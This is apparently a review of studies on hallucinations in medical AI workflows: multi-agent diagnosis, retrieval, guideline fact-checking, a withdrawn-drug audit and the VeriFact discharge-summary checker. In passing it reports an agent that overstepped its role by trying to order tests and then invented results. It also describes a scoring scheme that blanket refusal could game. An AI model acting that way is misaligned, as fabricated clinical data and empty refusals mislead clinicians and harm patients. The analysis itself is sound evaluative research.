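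A model can also reason step by step within a single call. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested this on Med-HALT, a benchmark for medical hallucinations. They defined hallucination broadly to include any misleading medical content. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and adding search results each reduced hallucinations, but neither came close to eliminating them. Models that were new at the time, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, hallucinated less to begin with and improved moderately but consistently with the extra reasoning.

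Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so a divided workflow has less to gain from adding reasoning steps, though the right steps can still help. DeepSeek-R1 reasons step by step by default, yet its accuracy on the stroke treatments rose from 68.5% to 83.0% in the divided workflow.

Asking a model to reason can also make its answers follow its sources less closely. In an experiment with 500 questions from the US medical licensing exam, prompts that asked for structured clinical reasoning raised the share of sentences without support in the retrieved text to 95–100%. The experiment measured support by similarity of wording, so many of these sentences may have been correct. But they would be hard to confirm in a workflow that checks statements against retrieved passages.

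### Information lost between agents

When several agents divide the work of a diagnosis, one model has to reason from the information that another chose to collect. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) studied how this can go wrong in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*. They used 2,380 real emergency cases of abdominal pain, half to select models and half to test complete systems. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis (an inflammation of the bowel) or an inflamed gallbladder.

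Bedi and colleagues compared AI systems that had to order examinations and tests, label each laboratory value as high, normal or low, and rank the possible diagnoses. Eight systems used one model for all three tasks, and 26 gave each task to a separate agent. The researchers compared every divided system with every single-model system. The divided systems were better at labelling laboratory values in 87.5% of these pairings, but better at diagnosis in only 52.9%.

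One divided system used the best-scoring model for each part: GPT-4o to order tests, GPT-4.1 to label the values and Gemini 2.0 Flash to diagnose. It named the right diagnosis first in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the best divided system and 75.6% for the best single model. These gaps are larger than typical because they compare it with the best of many systems, but it still beat only two of the 25 other divided systems and one of the eight single models.

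The system that used GPT-4o to order tests and Gemini to make the diagnosis invented test results in 165 of the 1,190 test cases (13.9%), while the best divided system did so in five (0.4%). The problem began when GPT-4o stopped ordering tests too early. It left out essential information in 7.1% of cases, particularly scans for patients with pancreatitis. Gemini then tried to order more tests, although its role did not allow this, and made up the results when none came.

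The best system used two of the same models in nearly opposite roles. Gemini ordered the tests and labelled the values, and GPT-4o made the diagnosis. Of the 174 cases that this system got right and the other got wrong, 81 involved invented test results and another 63 involved too little information.

The method of choosing the "best" models explains part of the failure. The score for ordering tests was the share of guideline recommendations a model covered, divided by the average number of tests it ordered, so it rewarded models that ordered few tests. Across all the systems, this score had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). Gemini had earned its top score for diagnosis on cases where it ordered its own tests, and nobody had measured how well it could diagnose from tests another model chose.

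A multi-agent system can perform poorly even when all its agents use the same model. DeepSeek-R1 made the right diagnosis in 74.9% of the selection cases when a single agent did all the work. Three DeepSeek-R1 agents that divided the work reached only 54% on the test cases. Bedi and colleagues treated the three-agent system as an outlier when they compared groups of systems.

The other systems with the same model in all three roles had a median accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 71.2% for those with three different models. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it may reflect a trade-off. Models from different families are less likely to make the same errors, which is useful in a checker, but they may pass information to each other less reliably.

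Ordinary code could probably have prevented much of the harm by comparing every result quoted in the diagnosis with the results the system had retrieved and stored, and flagging any without a match. Bedi and colleagues used a fixed sequence of agents with no such check and no way for the last agent to send a request back to the first.

### Adding retrieval and verification

Many divided workflows fetch parts of the patient's record for the model to use, and this can do more harm than good. An experiment on 100 synthetic patients compared four set-ups of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, running each set-up three times per patient.

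| Set-up | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 5.0% |
| RAG over raw clinical text | 43.6% |
| Structured data, single call | 8.4% |
| Structured data, several steps with verification | 21.1% |

For the last two set-ups, the researchers converted health records, imaging reports, genetic data and readings from wearable devices into machine-readable entries, each labelled with its source.

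They attribute the rise under RAG to the form of the retrieved information. Clinical notes are dense, and their meaning often depends on their order in time. A search that returns separate passages can cut a finding off from its date, or from a later note that overrides it, as with the apixaban dose. The model then has to infer how the passages fit together. The low rate for the model alone may also be partly an artefact, because a model with little patient data can give general answers with few claims that need support.

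Retrieval does not usually harm results this much. A meta-analysis of RAG in clinical tasks found that it improved the odds of a good result by about 35% on average. In the experiment with synthetic patients, the problem seems to be how the system prepared the data, since a single call with structured data came close to the original rate.

The comparison between the two structured set-ups is the most relevant to divided work, because both used restructured data. The multi-step workflow with verification made two and a half times as many unsupported claims as the single call. However, it missed the fewest contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment), at a rate of 4%, and clinicians rated its output the most useful.

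Both results may come from the same behaviour. A warning that a drug is unsafe for a particular patient is often an inference that the record does not state. A workflow that looks for dangers could therefore produce both more useful warnings and more "unsupported" claims. When the researchers tested parts of the system separately, the requirement to cite sources and the checks against safety constraints contributed most to the safety gains.

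The researchers describe the 8.4% rate as a 40% reduction from the baseline, but it is higher than the 5.0% they report for the model alone, so the figures should be read with some caution.

Results from radiology look much better. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that single-agent systems hallucinated in 8–15% of their outputs, and that cross-checking between several agents combined with RAG brought this close to zero. However, the test sets were synthetic or curated. The result is encouraging for the combination, but because the experiments added retrieval and checking together, they do not show how much dividing the work contributed.

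### Which change produced the gain

Much of the wider literature has the same problem. A 2026 meta-analysis by Zhu, Li and colleagues, *The Application Landscape Analysis of Multi-agent Collaboration Research in the Medical Field*, pooled eight studies comparing multi-agent systems with a single LLM. All eight tested how well the systems answered medical questions, including exam questions, so they provide little direct evidence about hallucinations in patient notes.

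The most useful part of the meta-analysis for judging what division contributes is its audit of whether the comparisons were fair. Three of the eight studies did not use the same base model with the same settings on both sides. Three did not give both sides the same access to search or other tools, and four did not report whether both sides had the same token budget. Only two met all three conditions, and none reported whether its developers had tuned their prompts on the test questions.

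A system that makes more model calls has more chances to find a good answer, so it can outperform a single call even if dividing the work does not help. But extra computation does not always improve results. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, cites a benchmark in which clinical agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens and took two to three times as long, but their accuracy gains of 0.5–8.9% were not statistically significant. It also cites another benchmark in which multi-agent collaboration did not consistently beat advanced single models on medical tasks.

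Dividing work sometimes reduces token use or running costs. In the batch experiment, GPT-4.1-mini used far fewer tokens with separate workers, so extra computation can't explain the workers' advantage. In 77% of the pairings Bedi and colleagues tested, the divided system was cheaper to run than the single model.

The table sets out what changed in each experiment along with the division of work, and how far the design separates the causes.

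| Experiment | What else changed | What the design can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Klang and colleagues, batches of jobs | Amount of unrelated text in each prompt | Not the orchestrator from simply running one job at a time |
| Wu and colleagues, headache | Guideline criteria, number of calls | Division from the criteria, but not from the extra calls |
| Yan and colleagues, stroke | Guideline steps, fixed options, summaries by DeepSeek-R1 | The contribution of each part to accuracy, but not to hallucinations |
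| Bedi and colleagues, abdominal pain | Choice of model for each role | The effect of different model combinations on diagnosis |
| Synthetic patients | Retrieval, structured data, verification | The form of the data from the workflow, but not division from verification |
| Radiology systems | Retrieval and cross-checking | None of the causes |

The best-supported benefit of dividing the work is that each call handles less material. This explains the results for large batches, and probably those for headache, where guideline criteria helped only after each agent had its own set. It would matter less for a short note that fits easily into one prompt. In the stroke study, the instructions improved treatment accuracy much more than the separate summary did. The safety gains for the synthetic patients came mainly from citations and constraint checks, which a developer could also apply to the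 output of a single call.

A clean test would give both sides the same model, source material and checker, and would let the single call use as much computation as the divided workflow, for example by writing several drafts and choosing between them. None of these experiments met all these conditions. Huang and colleagues matched the number of responses on their school maths problems, and found that a simple majority vote beat a debate between copies of the same model.

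## Experiments checking medical answers against guidelines and drug records

Several research groups have built systems that look up the claims in a model's answer in clinical guidelines, a medical database or on the web, instead of having the model check the answer from memory. Some also measured how often the check catches an error and how often it flags something correct, which the comparisons with single calls mostly left out. Nearly all these tests used prepared questions. Zhao et al. (2026) reviewed how researchers evaluate RAG in health care and found little work that tests fine-grained checking in real clinical workflows.

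### A cancer answer checked fact by fact

The most detailed of these experiments comes from the Technical University of Munich. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses clinical guidelines to answer questions about cancer treatment. In the main version, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, does all the writing and checking.

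The software first cuts the guidelines into short overlapping passages. When a question arrives, it finds the seven passages closest in meaning, and GPT-4o writes an answer from them. GPT-4o then splits the answer into atomic facts, typically seven. For each fact, the software searches the guidelines again for seven passages chosen for that fact alone, and GPT-4o labels the fact true or false. GPT-4o rewrites any fact labelled false and checks the new version, for up to three rounds. Finally, it rewrites the whole answer to include the corrected facts.

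Sensitivity and precision were both lower when Vladika and colleagues checked the facts against the passages GPT-4o had used to write the answer than when they ran a second search. Passages that suit the question as a whole may not cover every statement in the answer.

The system also accepts the question as a source. Otherwise, it would flag "the patient is 71 years old" as false, because no guideline mentions the patient. However, a wrong detail in the question will pass the check.

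GPT-4o has only two labels to choose from, although a fact can fail either because the guidelines contradict it or because the search found nothing about it. Another claim-checking framework for biomedical RAG compares each claim with the retrieved passages and with a knowledge graph, a database of known relations such as which drug treats which disease. It then reports contradicted claims separately from those with too little evidence, which helps developers tell whether an error came from the search or the writing. Separate reports also help with revision, since a claim without evidence may only need another search, while a contradicted dose needs correcting.

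### How many answers improved

Vladika and colleagues used 215 questions to develop and test the system. They tuned the prompts on 50 questions about prostate cancer, then tested the system on 60 new questions about prostate and breast cancer, 40 real cases from a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan a patient's treatment) and 65 neurology questions from another research group.

| Question set | Errors of any kind caught | Hallucinations caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
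|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (tuning) | 78% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (test) | 47% | 38% | 10% | 0% |
| Tumour-board cases | 46% | 25% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 52% | almost none to catch | 7.7% | 3% |

The check improved about 41 of the 215 answers and made nine worse. Most of the others did not change. In the test set, GPT-4o found nothing to correct in 88% of the answers.

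The test set has the most trustworthy ratings, because four blinded physicians judged it independently and a fifth settled ties. All four agreed on 85% of the verdicts. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.16, but Vladika and colleagues point out that this measure is low when nearly every fact is correct. The largest improvement, 50%, was on the tumour-board cases, whose ratings are much less trustworthy because they came from a single scientist, supervised by the radiation oncology expert who had written the system's prompts.

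Vladika and colleagues think the tumour-board answers improved most because guidelines contain no ready-made answer to a complicated case, which leaves more to fix in the first draft. That is plausible, but much of what the system fixed was probably not hallucination, because the raters also counted missing information and lack of context as errors. The published percentages imply that about 30 of the 519 facts in the tumour-board answers were hallucinated or incorrect, and that the check caught about eight of them. Yet 20 answers improved, so at least a dozen must have improved for some other reason, most likely because the rewrite added something the draft had left out. A clinician would welcome such additions, but they don't make the system better at catching false statements, of which it missed nearly three quarters.

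An earlier preprint, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025), gives somewhat different results. It reports that the check improved 12% to 40% of answers in the three cancer sets and made up to 8% worse. Some of the preprint's numbers also contradict each other. For the tumour-board cases, it gives a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 78% in the text and 91% in the table. The table's sensitivity of 44% and specificity of 100% average to 72%, which is the figure in the journal version. For the test set, the check caught 25% of inaccuracies according to the preprint's text and 50% according to its table. The journal version gives 50% in both text and table.

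The journal version reports that 50% of tumour-board answers improved, compared with 40% in the preprint, but precision on individual facts in those cases fell from 97% to 85%. The preprint also reported that GPT-4o never spoiled a correct fact it had wrongly flagged, while the journal version reports that it spoiled 17% of such facts.

### Where the 80% detection rate comes from

The journal article's abstract reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%. MedGemma 27B, an open medical model from Google, reached that rate on the prostate cancer questions used to tune the prompts. GPT-4o detected 50% of its hallucinations on the same questions, 38% on the test set and 25% on the tumour-board cases.

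GPT-4o's decline probably has two causes. Vladika and colleagues had refined the prompts until they worked well on the tuning questions, which probably inflated performance there, and the tumour-board cases were harder. But the comparison also rests on very few hallucinations. They made up only 1% or 2% of GPT-4o's facts, or roughly four in the tuning set, eight in the test set and four in the tumour-board cases. Catching one more in the tumour-board cases would have raised the detection rate there to 50%.

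MedGemma's 80% is also not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 50%, because each model checked its own answers. A model that makes cruder mistakes may catch a larger share of them and still produce a worse final text. The journal article gives enough detail to estimate how many facts still had an error after revision.

| Model | Facts with an error before | Errors caught | Facts with an error after (estimate) | Answers improved / made worse |
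|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 78% | 2% | 20% / 8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 13% | 83% | 4% | 30% / 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 46% | 8% | 20% / 4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 14% | 56% | 7% | 18% / 16% |
| Qwen 3 Medical 32B | 15% | 55% | 8% | 24% / 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20% | 61% | 9% | 8% / 6% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 21% | 33% | 14% | 4% / 10% |

The estimates add up the errors the model missed, the errors it caught but failed to fix, and the correct facts it made wrong. They cover all four kinds of error, but only for the tuning questions. MedGemma caught the largest share of errors but left about twice as many as GPT-4o, partly because it introduced errors into 44% of the correct facts it flagged by mistake.

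OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama 3, worsened more answers than it improved. Its facts became more accurate on average, so the problem probably arose when the model reassembled the answers. The evidence for this is clearer with GPT-4o. On the tuning questions, the raters found that it had improved every error it caught and made no correct fact worse, yet four of the 50 answers got worse. Vladika and colleagues attribute this to less relevant passages and hallucinations introduced during correction. Reassembly is the last step and nothing checks its output, so new errors can easily survive there. Ro and colleagues found that faults in the last step did the most damage in their workflows, so adding a final check of the reassembled answer seems sensible.

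The check improved answers less by an automated grader's scores than by the human raters' scores. The grader, GPT-4.1, scored answers to the tuning questions on seven qualities before and after the check. GPT-4o's correctness score stayed at 66 out of 100, and none of its other scores rose. Its completeness score fell only from 93 to 92, so the system did not remove errors from the answers by removing much of their content. MedGemma's scores rose significantly on several qualities, including completeness, but its correctness score rose only from 57 to 58.

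### More errors caught, more false alarms

A developer can often raise a checker's sensitivity by making it flag more statements, but this lowers its precision. Vladika and colleagues did this by adding worked examples to the prompts. About 34 of the 428 facts in the tuning answers had an error, so the percentages translate roughly as follows.

| Worked examples per prompt | Sensitivity | Precision | Errors caught | False alarms |
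|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 95% | 15 | 1 |
| One | 62% | 71% | 21 | 9 |
| Four | 78% | 61% | 27 | 17 |

Without examples, the check was right about almost everything it flagged, but it missed more than half the errors. With four examples, it caught about 12 more errors but also raised about 16 more false alarms. Vladika and colleagues chose four examples because they considered a missed hallucination worse than a false alarm, which the rewriting step can dismiss.

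Whether that reasoning holds depends on the model. On the tuning questions, GPT-4o introduced no errors into the correct facts it flagged, so its false alarms only added computing time. Llama 3 70B introduced errors into half of the correct facts it flagged, which makes the stricter prompt less worthwhile for that model.

The balance of sensitivity and precision also differed between question sets. With the same prompts, the final system had a sensitivity of 78% and a precision of 66% on the tuning questions, but 47% and 100% on the test set. A hospital that tunes a checker on one set of cases therefore can't assume it will catch the same share of errors on another.

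Vladika and colleagues also tried combining several GPT-4o verdicts on each fact. This slightly improved the overall balance between precision and sensitivity but lowered sensitivity, so they left it out.

### Whether ten times the tokens is worth it

The full process uses about ten times as many tokens as the first answer alone. Vladika and colleagues compared it with a simpler method, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. They tested both on AMEGA, a benchmark of 20 patient cases with 1,337 marking criteria taken from medical guidelines.

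Fact-checking raised the scores of all 16 models tested. But Self-Refine worked better for GPT-4o, raising its score from 25.4 to 28.3, compared with 26.5 for fact-checking. The small Llama 3.2 3B gained 4.4 points from fact-checking but only 0.8 from Self-Refine. Newer Gemini models gained about the same from both. Smaller models generally gained more from fact-checking, perhaps because they have less stored knowledge and do better on short, narrow tasks.

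GPT-4o's result seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that self-correction without outside information often lowers accuracy. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. Huang and colleagues used questions with one right answer, whereas AMEGA gives credit for each criterion an answer meets. A rewrite that mentions more tests and treatments can therefore score higher even if it also adds a false statement. So the benchmark shows that both methods help models follow guidelines, but it does not reliably show which removes more hallucinations. GPT-4o also marked the answers and may have favoured its own style. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model, started at only 16.0, and Vladika and colleagues suspect that their prompts suited GPT models better.

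Fact-checking can also link each statement to a guideline passage for the reader to inspect. When GPT-4o had to pick the passage supporting a statement, its first choice was right 75% of the time, and the right passage was among its top three 92% of the time. A randomised trial found that clinicians trusted recommendations more when they came with such links, though more trust is useful only if the recommendations are reliable.

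### Withdrawn drugs and the option to refuse

Guidelines and drug approvals change, and a model may keep recommending a drug it learned about before the change. *Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 103 multiple-choice questions. The expected answer to each is a drug, such as rofecoxib, that regulators have withdrawn, banned or given their strongest safety warning.

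The system uses one model in five roles. A router decides whether a question is medical, a "clinician" chooses an answer, and an extractor picks out the drug and the condition. An auditor then searches the web for bans and safety alerts and judges whether the drug is safe. The fifth role handles small talk and plays no part in the test. If the auditor rejects a drug, the drug goes on a banned list and the clinician tries again, up to three times. If the system finds no safe option, it refuses to recommend anything.

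Osama and colleagues tested five open models and found that the audit cut the hallucination rate from 96% to 38% on average, a drop of 58 percentage points. The rate fell by 53 points for the model that improved least, so their reported reduction of about 53% understates their results.

But the comparison is unfair to the single call, which had no web search, so the result combines the effect of dividing the work with the effect of up-to-date information. The single call's prompt also instructed the model to end by naming the correct option, so it had no obvious way to refuse, as the divided system could, even if its output flagged a possible problem with the drug. A fairer test would give the single call the same search results and permission to refuse.

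The scoring makes this worse. Every definite answer loses a quarter of a point, whichever drug the model chose, and a refusal loses nothing. Recommending a safe alternative therefore scores no better than recommending rofecoxib, and a system could get a perfect score by refusing every question without reading it.

Refusal can confound any measurement of hallucination, because a system can lower its rate by being right more often or by answering less often. If a is the share of questions it answers and e is the share of those answers that are unsafe, the share of all questions that get an unsafe answer is

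a × e

The hallucination rate that Osama and colleagues report is in effect *a*, because it counts every definite answer. They also report how often the models chose the expected drug, which they call accuracy. Dividing that accuracy by *a* gives an estimate of *e*. The table averages results across the five models and treats the expected drug as the only unsafe choice.

| | Single call | With audit |
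|---|---|---|
| Questions answered (a) | 96% | 38% |
| Answers that name the expected drug (e) | 89% | 79% |
| Questions where the system recommends that drug (a × e) | 86% | 30% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from refusals. When the audited system answered, it still recommended the problem drug about four times out of five. If the single-call system had refused a random 60% of the questions, it would have recommended the problem drug for about 34% of all questions, close to the audited system's 30%.

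The refusals were presumably not random, and declining to recommend a withdrawn drug is the right response. But every question has a problem drug as its expected answer, so the experiment can't show how often the audit would also block a safe drug. Some of the refusals may also have been wrong, because doctors can still prescribe many drugs that carry the strongest warning. To measure specificity as well as sensitivity, researchers need a matching set of questions with safe answers.

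Some evidence suggests that search alone would not have been enough. Osama and colleagues put a few of these questions to commercial models with web browsing, including GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.3 stated that a drug had been off the market but still chose it. This favours a separate check that can block an answer. But there were only a handful of examples, and a multiple-choice question pushes a model to pick an option.

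The audit also missed many drugs that it should have been able to catch. Depending on the model, 14% to 26% of calls to the individual roles produced no usable output. This could explain some of the misses if the system lets an answer through when a check fails in this way. A clinical system should stop instead. Osama and colleagues describe their system as deterministic, but its auditor is a language model interpreting search results. An ordinary program that looked up each drug in a list of withdrawn products would probably do better on these questions, which came from a drug database. A model would still be useful for harder cases, such as a drug banned for one condition but allowed for another.

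### Compulsory web search and simple rules

MedROAD V2, an electronic record system with an assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude, had a larger relative reduction in hallucinations. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026), which describes the system's successor, reports that web search cut V2's hallucinations from 10% to 3%.

It is hard to tell from these two numbers which errors the search removed. Boulanger gives separate rates for V2 without such safeguards: 10–30% for fabricated citations, 15–25% for errors in drug doses and 10–20% for errors in the details of guidelines. Each of these is as high as the overall rate of 10% or more, so the rates must use different denominators. Fabricated citations were the largest category. They are also the easiest to catch with a search, because a paper either exists or doesn't, whereas the right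 dose depends on the patient. The drop to 3% may therefore reflect better references more than better treatment advice.

The successor, MedROAD V3, has no web search. It predicts which heart patients in intensive care are about to deteriorate, and Claude writes a three-sentence explanation of each alert. Ordinary code then checks whether the numbers in the explanation match the data Claude received and whether it follows a set of rules. If an explanation fails, the system replaces it with a fixed template.

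Boulanger ran these checks on 180 explanations. They rejected seven, all wrongly. Four contained the phrase "white blood cell count", and the word "white" triggered a rule against demographic descriptions. The other three mentioned the next 12 hours, and 12 was not in the list of permitted values. Boulanger reports that every rejection these checks have made on real output has been a false alarm, and claims no detection rate. These mistakes do little harm because the clinician still gets the alert through the fallback template.

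The same checks could not detect a real error. A bug made the data-preparation software label every change in a blood test as "rising", even when the value had fallen. Claude could then report that a patient's troponin, a marker of heart damage, was rising when it was falling. The checking code compared only numbers, so it would have passed the sentence. A checker that compared meaning would have passed it too, because the error was in the text Claude received, much as the old apixaban dose was in the extracted facts.

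### Seven models and a medical vocabulary

Scientific Frontline's *AI Without Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment at Binghamton University in which Ahmed Abdeen Hamed and Luis Rocha gave seven open models symptoms in plain language. Each model had to consult a database of medical terminology and return the official term with its identification number. The models' answers were then put to a vote.

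Across 10,000 experiments, 76.85% of the answers had support from at least four of the seven models, and the rest had support from two or three. Every term matched an entry in the database, a result the announcement describes as "no hallucinations".

The lookup shows only that a term exists, not that it fits the patient's description. If someone reports that the room is spinning and the models return the official term for fainting, the term will pass the lookup even though it is wrong. Agreement between the models is some evidence that they chose correctly, but it is weaker evidence than seven independent votes would be, because different models often make the same mistakes. Models that consult the same database may share even more mistakes, for example if a search for "spinning" returns the same unsuitable entry to all of them.

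*From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, an earlier test of ChatGPT, used a more demanding check. The study had ChatGPT generate links between diseases and symptoms, drugs or genes. It looked up each term in standard medical vocabularies, then searched PubMed abstracts for evidence of the link itself. A similar check on the symptom task would compare the chosen terms with a clinician's choices for the same descriptions. The models' votes could help decide which cases to check. In 23% of cases, no term received votes from more than three of the seven models, and a workflow could send those cases to a person instead of accepting the term with the most votes.

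## Experiments checking clinical summaries against the patient's record

Discharge summaries consist mostly of statements about one patient, such as whether the patient took apixaban and at what dose. A system that checks these statements has to search the patient's own record, because a guideline can show only whether apixaban is a reasonable drug for people with a certain condition.

A patient's record is harder to use as a reference than a guideline, which experts edit until it is consistent and which is the same for everyone. The record covers one person, grows every day and keeps outdated facts alongside the ones that replaced them. A model also can't have learned the record in training, so its training can't make up for anything the search misses.

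Checking a claim against the record takes some medical knowledge. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels. The medication list contains only "nitroprusside", so the checker has to know that it is a vasodilator. In their system, an LLM writes a database query that combines the patient's medication table with a table of medical relationships.

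### How VeriFact reaches a verdict

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) at Stanford tested *VeriFact*, the most thoroughly documented system of this kind, on the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. For each of 100 patients from the MIMIC-III database, they checked both the physician's original and a version that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, wrote from the notes of that stay.

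The system first divides the summary into statements, which are either whole sentences or atomic facts that Llama extracts. It divides the patient's notes in the same way and stores the resulting facts with their dates and note types. For each statement in the summary, it then retrieves up to 50 facts from the record. The best version searches by both meaning and wording, and a second model sorts the results by relevance.

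Finally, Llama compares the statement with the retrieved facts and gives one of three labels, with a reason. "Supported" means the facts fully back the statement. "Not supported" means they contradict it or back only part of it. "Not addressed" means the statement doesn't appear in them. Such a statement may be a hallucination or something new that the clinician wants to add.

In one model-written summary, a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct needed drugs to raise his blood pressure and a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact split this claim in two and rejected the half about the tube, because nursing notes showed that staff had put it in for a procedure. It also rejected the claim that he had a history of heart muscle disease, and it found no mention of vomiting in his record. It accepted the other 27 of the summary's 30 atomic facts.

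One of the worked examples in the judge's instructions wrongly describes an HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of 6.8% as normal, although doctors diagnose diabetes from 6.5%. The example's verdict, that 6.8% does not support "poorly controlled diabetes", is still correct. But the error shows that mistaken medical knowledge can enter a checker's comparison even when that comparison is supposed to rest on the record.

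### VeriFact and clinicians compared

To find out how often VeriFact was right, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements, with three assigned to each statement. They could search all the patient's notes except the discharge summary. The majority label became the reference answer, and additional physicians settled the 478 statements where all three disagreed.

The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. At that rate, one clinician would need over an hour to check the 28 atomic facts in a typical model-written summary, which is a good reason to automate the work if the automatic checks are reliable.

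The paper's abstract compares VeriFact's best result, 92.7% agreement with the reference answers, with 88.5% agreement between clinicians. But the first figure is for whole sentences and the second is for atomic facts. The table compares VeriFact with clinicians separately for each kind of text, using VeriFact's best settings for each.

| Text | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the majority |
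|---|---|---|
| Model-written, atomic facts | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Physician-written, atomic facts | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Physician-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

VeriFact's lead on model-written sentences is therefore larger than the abstract suggests, but on atomic facts there is almost no lead at all.

Even this comparison favours VeriFact, because it measures VeriFact against a majority vote and the clinicians against each other. When two clinicians outvote a third, two of the three match the majority, but only one of the three possible pairs agrees. If three-way splits are rare, 88.5% agreement between pairs on atomic facts means that the average clinician matched the majority about 94% of the time, and the equivalent figure for sentences is about 92%. These estimates favour the clinicians, because each clinician's own vote helped decide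 the majority. A fair benchmark for atomic facts is probably between 88.5% and 94%, which puts VeriFact at the bottom of the range, but on sentences it looks about as good as a clinician, or better.

Chung and colleagues also tried 72 combinations of settings on the same data and reported the best result. This probably overstates the system's performance only slightly, because several similar combinations scored within about a point of the best one.

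HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports 93.2% agreement for the version in the journal *NEJM AI*, again compared with 88.5% for the clinicians.

### What the overall agreement hides

Overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a checker finds errors, because most statements in the model-written summaries were correct. The published agreement statistics imply that clinicians considered more than 90% of the atomic facts in these summaries supported. A program that labelled every fact "supported" would have matched the clinicians slightly more often than VeriFact did, while finding no errors.

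Comparing VeriFact with a program that labels every fact as supported also gives a rough idea of VeriFact's precision. Relative to that program, VeriFact gains a point of agreement for every unsupported fact it flags and loses one for every supported fact it flags. Its agreement was lower than the program's (89.3% when the two negative labels count as one), so it must have flagged more supported facts than unsupported ones, which puts its precision on these atomic facts below 50%. The same statistics suggest that it also missed a substantial share of the unsupported facts, but the rounding is too heavy to calculate a reliable sensitivity.

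Some of the "false alarms" may have been right, because the clinicians were unsure about these statements too. Among atomic facts from model-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Selecting disputed facts is bound to lower agreement, but 34% is still very low. If the three clinicians had split two to one on every fact, agreement would have been 33%, so all three rarely agreed that a fact was unsupported.

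Disagreement among physicians makes it hard to measure how well a checker finds hallucinations. The reference answers are less reliable for the statements that matter most than for those everyone accepts. For example, one physician may accept "the patient's condition improved" after finding one better blood pressure reading, while another wants to see the improvement documented in a note.

VeriFact was also bad at telling "not supported" from "not addressed". It tended to choose "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed", and it never used "not addressed" for sentences from model-written summaries. For example, it labelled the history of heart muscle disease in the man with the infected bile duct "not supported", even though the reason it gave was that the retrieved facts did not mention the condition. In a workflow that corrects contradictions and sends unmentioned statements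 to the clinician, this mistake would lead the system to rewrite statements it should have sent to the clinician. Merging the two labels hardly changed agreement on model-written summaries but raised it by 10 to 15 points on physicians' summaries, where far more statements had no counterpart in the notes.

### How much of the record the judge sees

VeriFact's results depended most on the number of facts from the record. With the best search method, facts in date order and all of the patient's admissions included, agreement on model-written atomic facts rose as follows.

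| Record facts retrieved per statement | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% |
| 10 | 77.3% |
| 25 | 85.3% |
| 50 | 88.8% |

Given only a few facts, the judge often rejects true statements because the supporting evidence is elsewhere in the record. Chung and colleagues stopped at 50 facts because of hardware limits, while agreement was still rising. Newer models can read much longer inputs, so a current version could presumably retrieve several hundred facts or, for a short hospital stay, skip the search and read all the notes. But a longer list could also give a false statement more chances to match something.

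Limiting the search to the current admission lowered agreement from 88.8% to 83.6%, even though the model had written its summaries from that admission alone. Perhaps older notes contained full details of parts of the medical history that the newer ones covered only briefly.

The order of the facts can also change the verdict. One statement to be checked was that a patient was confused because he had taken Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. Of the seven facts the search returned, two from physicians' notes attributed the confusion to an infection. Another, from a nurse's note, recorded that he had taken Ambien instead of methadone but did not link the pill to the confusion. When the system sorted the facts by relevance, the judge answered "not supported" and cited the infection. When it sorted them by date, the judge answered "supported" and cited the nurse's note.

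This kind of mistake is worrying because models also invent causes when they write notes, as Asgari and colleagues found. Chung and colleagues conclude that the judge was insensitive to the order of the facts, since no format was consistently best. But with 50 facts and the best search method, agreement on model-written atomic facts was 88.8% in date order and 86.0% in order of relevance. Running the judge twice with the facts in different orders would be an easy way to find unstable verdicts like this one.

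### Errors that division creates

Researchers first used atomic facts to check model-written biographies against Wikipedia. Most sentences in those biographies divide cleanly into separate facts, but clinical sentences often don't. For example, one model-written summary listed four tests (a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram) as showing no evidence of three conditions: an acute heart or lung problem, an infection of the heart's lining, and orbital cellulitis (an infection around the eye).

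A reader understands that each test ruled out whatever it can detect. Llama paired tests with conditions, and one resulting fact was that the echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart, so it can't show anything about the eye. Four tests and three conditions allow 12 such pairs, and most make little or no medical sense.

The original sentence may have been correct, but the checker now has to assess a nonsensical statement. If it rejects the statement, the workflow may change a sentence that contained no error. If it accepts the statement because some note rules out orbital cellulitis, the summary is credited with a fact it never stated. Either way, the error rate partly reflects how the summary was divided into statements.

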